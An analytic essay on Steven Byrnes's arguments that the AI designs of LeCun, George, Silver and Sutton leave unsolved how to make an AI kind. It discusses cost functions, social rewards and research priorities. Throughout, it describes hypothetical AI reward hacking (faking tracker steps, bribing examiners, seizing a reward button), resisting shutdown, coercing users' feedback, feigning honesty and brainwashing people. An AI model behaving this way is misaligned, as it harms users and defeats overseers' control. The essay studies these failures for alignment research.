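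Engineers could also add a penalty for unfamiliar plans, which Byrnes calls "a kernel of a promising research direction". It would exclude many of the faulty plans in the example above. But the most obvious versions would also exclude new ideas, which would severely limit an AI built for research. He later added that developers disappointed with such an AI would reduce the penalty until the original problem returned. The tradeoff looks acceptable for a household robot, because few owners want it to find new ways of doing simple tasks such as carrying a bottle.

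### Copying the plans of a language model

Leventov points out in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* that people have the same troubles. Social media, cults and pornography exploit drives that evolved before any of them existed, and AI developers pursue plans that look brilliant to them. Leventov recommends better incentives in the society around the AI, and reasoning from scientific theories instead of intuition. Leventov also suggests giving AIs data from brain implants so that they could detect unhappiness more directly, though this might be more dangerous than useful. The data would make a forced smile less convincing, but would do little about the heroin, because heroin acts on the brain itself.

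Byrnes had objected that he couldn't picture the code for such reasoning. In late May 2023 Leventov responded by proposing an "exemplary actor", a then-hypothetical language model at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6 with approved textbooks on ethics, rationality, physics and other subjects. The model drafts a plan, reads one textbook, criticises the plan from that point of view and revises it. It does the same with each of the other textbooks, and keeps cycling through them all until none leads to a substantial change.

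Engineers would have the exemplary actor write plans for any number of imaginary situations and train a planner like LeCun's on those plans. One network would learn to turn written plans into the planner's internal representations, and another would learn to explain the planner's plans in words. Because the planner would learn from examples which plans to produce, Leventov drops the cost module.

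This removes the score for smiles, but it requires a language model whose plans are already good enough to copy. Leventov admits this and concludes that LeCun's design probably won't help unless such a system exists first. When a reader asked why anyone who had one would use it to train a second AI, Leventov answered that there didn't seem to be much reason, although the second AI might think faster and understand the physical world better.

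In a similar exchange under Byrnes's own post, a commenter suggested that GPT-4 had, in a sense, extracted human moral reasoning from text. Byrnes answered that GPT-4 is a different kind of system, and that he knew of no method for getting a plausible version of the human brain's intrinsic cost from films or internet text. The exemplary actor doesn't provide such a cost function either, because it uses examples instead. Its safety depends on how well the planner imitates those examples in situations they don't cover, which is another out-of-distribution problem.

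### Byrnes's search for a social reward

Byrnes's claim that LeCun's sketch will "almost definitely" produce AIs that want to kill people is stronger than these arguments justify. They give good reason to expect that the sketch won't reliably produce kindness, but Byrnes himself says that what such an AI would want instead is unpredictable. His weaker claim, that nobody has a proposal good enough to inspire strong confidence, is better supported, and he applies it to his own work. In 2023 he said it seemed at least possible that an AI based on some of his ideas wouldn't want to kill people, but that none of them gave strong reason to believe this.

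Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists because most people have kind impulses, and something in the brain must produce them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he sees the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts out largely blank, and a mostly hard-wired steering subsystem sets its goals and rewards. The steering subsystem does roughly the same job as LeCun's intrinsic cost. Byrnes guesses that fully describing it would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but nobody knows what those lines are.

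Byrnes has concentrated on two rewards that might produce kindness. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025) describes Approval Reward as strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A person with this reward feels good when the other person seems to feel good, and comes to want the other person to like him and what he is doing. Both rewards depend on what the AI believes a person is feeling, whereas the Prosociality Score Model depends on what a frame of video looks like.

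In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects that a powerful AI with Sympathy Reward alone would strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, the same outcome he had raised in his critique of LeCun. He hopes Approval Reward would counteract this, because in people it develops into pride, respect for other people's wishes and a sense of what sort of person one is.

To build these rewards, programmers would have the AI watch a lot of video, then look inside it for its concepts of human emotions and label them. Detectors for faces and speech would help direct its attention to people. Watching video could train sympathy, but approval would need live conversation with people who react to what the AI does.

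Making an AI want approval is also dangerous, because it could brainwash people into admiring it. An AI that is honest for fear of being caught might stop once it is clever enough to escape detection. Byrnes also suspects that an AI would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. His favoured remedy is to make the AI dislike confusion and delight in understanding, hoping it will come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and admits that the idea partly reflects his own temperament.

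The conflict between a fixed score and a changing world model creates a dilemma here too. If the AI keeps updating its gut reactions from labelled examples, it will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what people meant by them. If it stops updating them, its understanding of the world will change until the old reactions lose their meaning. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards continued updating because people already live that way.

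Byrnes says this is very far from a worked-out plan with tests for each assumption. He expects his favourite approach to fail, but thinks the alternatives look even worse. He now wants to study why human personalities differ. If inborn drives of different strengths make some people care more about the truth than about approval, those differences might show which settings to give an AI.

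## Arguing with AI designers about their own proposals

Byrnes describes *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* as largely a shortened version of his earlier series on brain-like AI, with the terminology changed to match LeCun's. He made the change so that an AI designer could follow the argument in familiar terms.

Byrnes begins by quoting all the specifics in LeCun's paper about the intrinsic cost, so that readers can check his interpretation. He accepts that the design may lead to powerful AI, and even to kind AI if someone works out what to put in the cost module. Where LeCun's wording is too vague to test, Byrnes supplies a mechanism, the Prosociality Score Model, and shows how it could fail. He allows that LeCun may answer "No you moron, that's not what I meant". He ends by presenting the missing part of the design as an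 interesting technical problem that LeCun is more qualified than most people to work on, and offers to talk.

Byrnes's focus on LeCun's own plan makes the disagreement much narrower. LeCun could dismiss a general warning about AI as speculation about machines nobody has designed, but he can't say that about his own design. He could answer Byrnes completely by writing down a cost function and giving good reasons to expect it to work.

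### Why each design needs its own argument

Byrnes thinks each way of building AI has its own alignment problem, partly because the designs are structured differently. In a design like LeCun's, Byrnes can assume the world model and the critic are separate parts. Each may contain a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret, but programmers know where it is stored, what it does and how it learns. They could therefore, for example, inspect or retrain the critic on its own.

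One commenter asked whether the problem Byrnes described was simply the whole alignment problem, seeing the same difficulties in a new setting. Byrnes replied that his title says "an" unsolved problem, not "the" unsolved problem. The commenter answered that the names of the parts could mislead, since the critic might never learn to forecast the cost properly and the actor might learn to pursue something other than what the critic favours. Byrnes said he could call the reward function "function #5829" and still explain step by step why the system would try to kill people.

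Knowing where a part is stored answers the complaint about names, but it doesn't show that the part does its job. For LeCun's actor, this worry applies mostly to the fast habits of Mode-1, which a network learns by copying. In Mode-2, the actor searches directly for plans with a low cost, so it has less room to develop a different aim.

The method is weakest where Byrnes has to guess what a designer means. When a commenter objected that LeCun's cost module doesn't receive video frames, Byrnes said he had thought of this but hadn't wanted to address every possible interpretation of the paper. Peter McCluskey, who had suggested learning about feelings from text and video, didn't think that would be enough for safety either, but said it implied LeCun was "less nutty" than Byrnes's version of him. Neither correction fixes the plan, since a fixed score would still have to work in unfamiliar situations.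 But such errors make it easy for a designer to dismiss the whole post as a misreading. Because LeCun later emphasized guardrails, someone making the argument today would also have to revise part of it.

### Which research should come first

Byrnes expects some readers to see nothing wrong with how briefly LeCun's paper treats motivation. It is a vision paper, so LeCun is brief about everything, and he posted it on a site where people could comment, as Byrnes did. Both men think a solution probably exists, so to these readers research would seem to be working as it should.

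Byrnes disagrees because of what LeCun proposes to build. He asks readers to imagine a position paper about using bioengineering to create a new intelligent species. The paper has only a few sentences on how to make the species care about people or stay under human control, and following them would probably produce high-functioning sociopaths. Byrnes thinks all other work on the program should then stop until someone solves this problem.

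Byrnes argues that the problem of making an AI kind may have no solution. Kind people are decent evidence that it has one, but kindness might depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would not be feasible for an AI. In that case, completing the rest of LeCun's design would produce only "a recipe for summoning demons". Byrnes also argues that finding a solution might take a long time, even with trial and error. Someone could publish a recipe for capable, self-interested AI before anyone knew how to make a friendly AI that could help people defend themselves.

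To see when the order of research matters, suppose the architecture needs 10 years of work and the motivation problem needs 15. The table gives the number of years in which people could build a capable AI but not a kind one.

| Schedule | If all the motivation research can start now | If its last 6 years require a finished architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Start on motivation once the architecture is finished | 15 | 15 |
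| Work on both from now on | 5 | 6 |
| Work on both, but pause the architecture for 5 years | 0 | 6 |

Starting the motivation research now helps a great deal in both cases. The pause helps only if researchers can do nearly all of that work without a finished architecture, and there is some reason to doubt that they can. Byrnes was unsure how a fixed cost could read a world model that keeps learning, and the answer may depend on how the world model works. Hu, Dubost and colleagues also found and corrected misleading distances by working with real JEPA planners.

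Byrnes thinks researchers already have enough information to make progress. In 2024 he argued that more detail about how the cortex learns would basically not help, because the circuits behind human drives are mainly elsewhere, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. His argument supports starting now, but it doesn't show that researchers could finish without a working system to test.

A pause by one laboratory would also achieve little if others continued, and Byrnes was unenthusiastic at the time about government regulation of large training runs. The order he proposes therefore depends mostly on researchers choosing to wait. What they publish also matters, because nobody could withdraw a dangerous design once it had spread. LeCun strongly advocates open-source development, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

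The strongest reason to pause other work and study motivation first would be a short interval between obvious success and danger. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, Byrnes guessed that superintelligence would arrive zero to two years after AI of LeCun's type began to do impressive things, such as using language and solving problems that the language models of the time could not. If he is right, researchers who wait for a clear signal before starting on motivation will almost certainly be too late. If progress is slower, they can learn from weak systems first. Byrnes makes a good case for giving motivation research much higher priority now, but his case for stopping all other work depends on this guess and on how much researchers can do in advance.

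### LeCun's silence

Byrnes also complained that LeCun's public statements gave him the strong impression that LeCun opposed any work on the problem. He asked LeCun, if this was wrong, to say directly that the problem was worth working on, and thought that saying so would make a huge difference.

In his October 2025 comment, Byrnes wrote that he was "pretty sure" LeCun knew about the post but had not responded. LeCun does not appear to have responded since. Byrnes added that LeCun and his collaborators had not shown "the slightest interest" in helping, and called himself arguably the only person on Earth working on the alignment problem for LeCun's design. That overlooks Leventov, who had proposed repairs in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, though these were suggestions rather than a sustained research program.

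LeCun's silence is weak evidence about whether Byrnes is right, because prominent researchers leave most criticism unanswered. One commenter on the 2023 post, who agreed with all of it, suspected that LeCun avoided the subject for emotional reasons, and guessed that he disliked it because the people raising it might slow AI down. The commenter worried more about polarisation, since LeCun was the loudest voice on his side and others might gather around him into a camp hostile to AI safety. The commenter wanted critics to engage LeCun in ways that would avoid this. That advice is sensible, but the guess about LeCun's feelings undermines it, because few people want to join a discussion in which strangers attribute their opinions to an emotional problem.

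### A reply to Dileep George

In July 2024 Byrnes used a similar method in a post addressed to Dileep George, a DeepMind researcher who works on AI and neuroscience, and to others with similar views. George had co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build AI, with Jeff Hawkins in 2005. Byrnes assumed what these readers already believed, that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the learning algorithm of the human cortex might. George compares language models to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. Byrnes accepted that the comparison might be right, which let him skip an argument about language models that would have taken over the discussion.

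LeCun had written too little about his AI's motives, but Byrnes couldn't recall George discussing the subject at all. Byrnes listed seven replies George might give and answered each, rather than guessing at one mechanism. If George thought engineers could leave motivation out, Byrnes would reply that people want AGI to invent things and build factories, which takes planning toward a goal. If George thought good motives would develop naturally, Byrnes would point to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games. With a reward that is always zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and never start helping the ghosts in Pac-Man. If George thought he already knew how to give an AI good motives, Byrnes would ask for pseudocode.

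George hoped to keep powerful AI as a tool, and Byrnes responded by asking whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. To answer, people have to say what the tool could do, and he finds that many who say they believe in AGI expect humans to remain better at business.

Byrnes considered seven possible replies, which made him less likely to miss George's real view than LeCun's, but he could examine each only briefly. He later cited a 2024 blog post by George as an example of another view, that the problem will go away once AI is clever enough to understand what its programmers meant. Byrnes answers that the computer still runs the reward function as written, so an AI could understand what the programmers wanted and have no reason to care.

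### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more detailed proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience instead of from human data. The agents would get their rewards from measurable signals in the world, such as profits, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might base rewards on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top and signals from the world below.

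Byrnes agreed with what "The Era of Experience" forecast about learning from experience, and replied to the rest of the paper in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An AI rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching the AI off. An AI rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable AI could force the user to give good feedback.

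Byrnes had to guess how the two levels would work. He imagined a small learning system choosing weights for 100 signals, and called the result a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thought every reward function it could choose would be dangerous. His examples show that the obvious choices could go badly wrong, but they don't prove that no combination is safe. Silver had said on a podcast that an AI told to make paperclips would change course once people became distressed, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Silver's suggestion would help as long as the AI can't control the people giving the feedback, and Byrnes's objection applies once it can.

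A commenter suggested that the danger might limit itself, because an AI that is good at gaming its rewards might learn to write convincing but worthless research papers instead of becoming more capable. Developers would then have to solve much of the problem before they could build anything powerful. Byrnes replied with a simple scheme in which a person asks an AI to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after checking that the money is in the bank. The AI gets nothing for a fake result, so until it can seize the button, its owners can profit from it without making it care about anyone.

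Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, because people can't check a safety argument as easily as a bank balance. His answer to the commenter depends on AI being able to learn from rare rewards, which he regards as a requirement for AGI anyway. If AI can do this, the commenter's hope is poorly founded for any task whose results people can eventually check.

Byrnes was much harsher on Silver and Sutton than he had been on LeCun. He wrote that the well-known flaws in their ideas were a strong sign that they were "not actually trying", and suggested a new title for their paper with a subtitle about sociopathic AIs murdering the reader's children. But he wrote that Silver could do much better, and urged him to work on the problem with the effort he had put into AlphaGo.

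Sutton replied on X by the next day, and Byrnes answered with his own thread. Only the ruder of the two posts got a reply from its target, though two cases are too few to show that tone made the difference.

Byrnes and Sutton disagree about more than reward functions. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that granting advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. Byrnes later responded to two objections that he said were inspired mainly by Sutton: that choosing an AI's reward function infringes on its autonomy, and that AIs will be nice to people if people are nice to them. To the first, Byrnes replied that his own inborn drives lead him to love his children, and he still considers himself free. An AI has no natural reward function for programmers to respect, because they start with an empty file and have to write something.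 To the second, he replied that many Native American groups were generous to European colonists and suffered terribly anyway.

### From one design to a whole family

These answers come from a Q&A that Byrnes published in July 2026, which extended the argument to any AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning. He called this a "terrifying" way to build AGI, though he didn't say it was certain to end in disaster. He compared it to space travel, which is also terrifying but people do anyway. Enthusiasts and skeptics can both study how a rocket might kill its crew. But he wants people to wait to build this kind of AI until someone has a much better plan for making it friendly.

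Byrnes listed organisations that are trying to build the kind of AI he considers dangerous, including LeCun's AMI Labs, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab, Numenta and his own employer, Astera. Because he included Astera, his argument is harder to dismiss as an attack on rivals. The list also suggests that the argument has had little effect on AI builders. There is no sign that LeCun, George, Silver or Sutton changed his research plans because of it, and three of them now have laboratories on his list.

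Byrnes's broader argument depends less on guessing what one author meant. He invites readers to propose any reward function they like, then imagines an AI ruthlessly maximising it. Even a harmless-sounding reward for a supervisor's approval could lead such an AI to kidnap the supervisor's children to get that approval. This is a good way to find flaws, but it doesn't show that a particular training process would produce an AI that exploits them. To show that, a critic has to examine the details of the design, as Byrnes did with LeCun's.

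### Why the argument leaves out language models

Byrnes doesn't apply the argument directly to today's language models, because he thinks they get their abilities mostly by imitating people. During its main training, a model learns to produce the word that comes next in a text, so it picks up human habits, including kind ones, without needing a reward for kindness. An agent like LeCun's learns to predict what people will do, but it copies them only if copying serves its goals. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that when a language model acts kindly, people can be reasonably confident that it isn't hiding complete indifference to them, though he added several caveats.

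Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes estimates that even if this took half the computing effort, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gains in training. He also points out that models still write their reasoning in mostly readable language, although the reward usually depends only on the answer. If reinforcement learning had transformed the models, he would expect their reasoning to look much stranger.

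Several readers objected that a small amount of information can make a large difference. One noted that knowing which pastry a certain bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but has no bearing on safety, while the model's goals might take up very little space and matter enormously. Byrnes agreed about the pastry but replied that imitation shapes goals too. A model that has only learned to continue text may complete "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, the same tendency can lead to real actions. He also changed a heading that said reinforcement learning contributed far less to a model's capabilities, so that it referred only to information. The correction matters because the 0.01% figure doesn't measure how much of a model's motivation comes from either kind of training.

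The friendliness of current AI agents is more direct evidence. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* approached Byrnes after finding that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. The host wanted to know how this should affect expectations of disaster. Byrnes answers in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that he mainly worries about much more powerful future systems, which he expects to work differently from today's language models even if they come out of language model research.

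Victor Levoso objected in the comments that language models involve more and more reinforcement learning, which should make Byrnes less certain that older evidence about them still applies. Levoso thought an optimist could also argue that the models might become strongly goal-directed and still have human-like goals, because they began by imitating people. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning pushes language models towards ruthlessness, but he admits he can't calculate from first principles how much of it would wear away a model's kindness.
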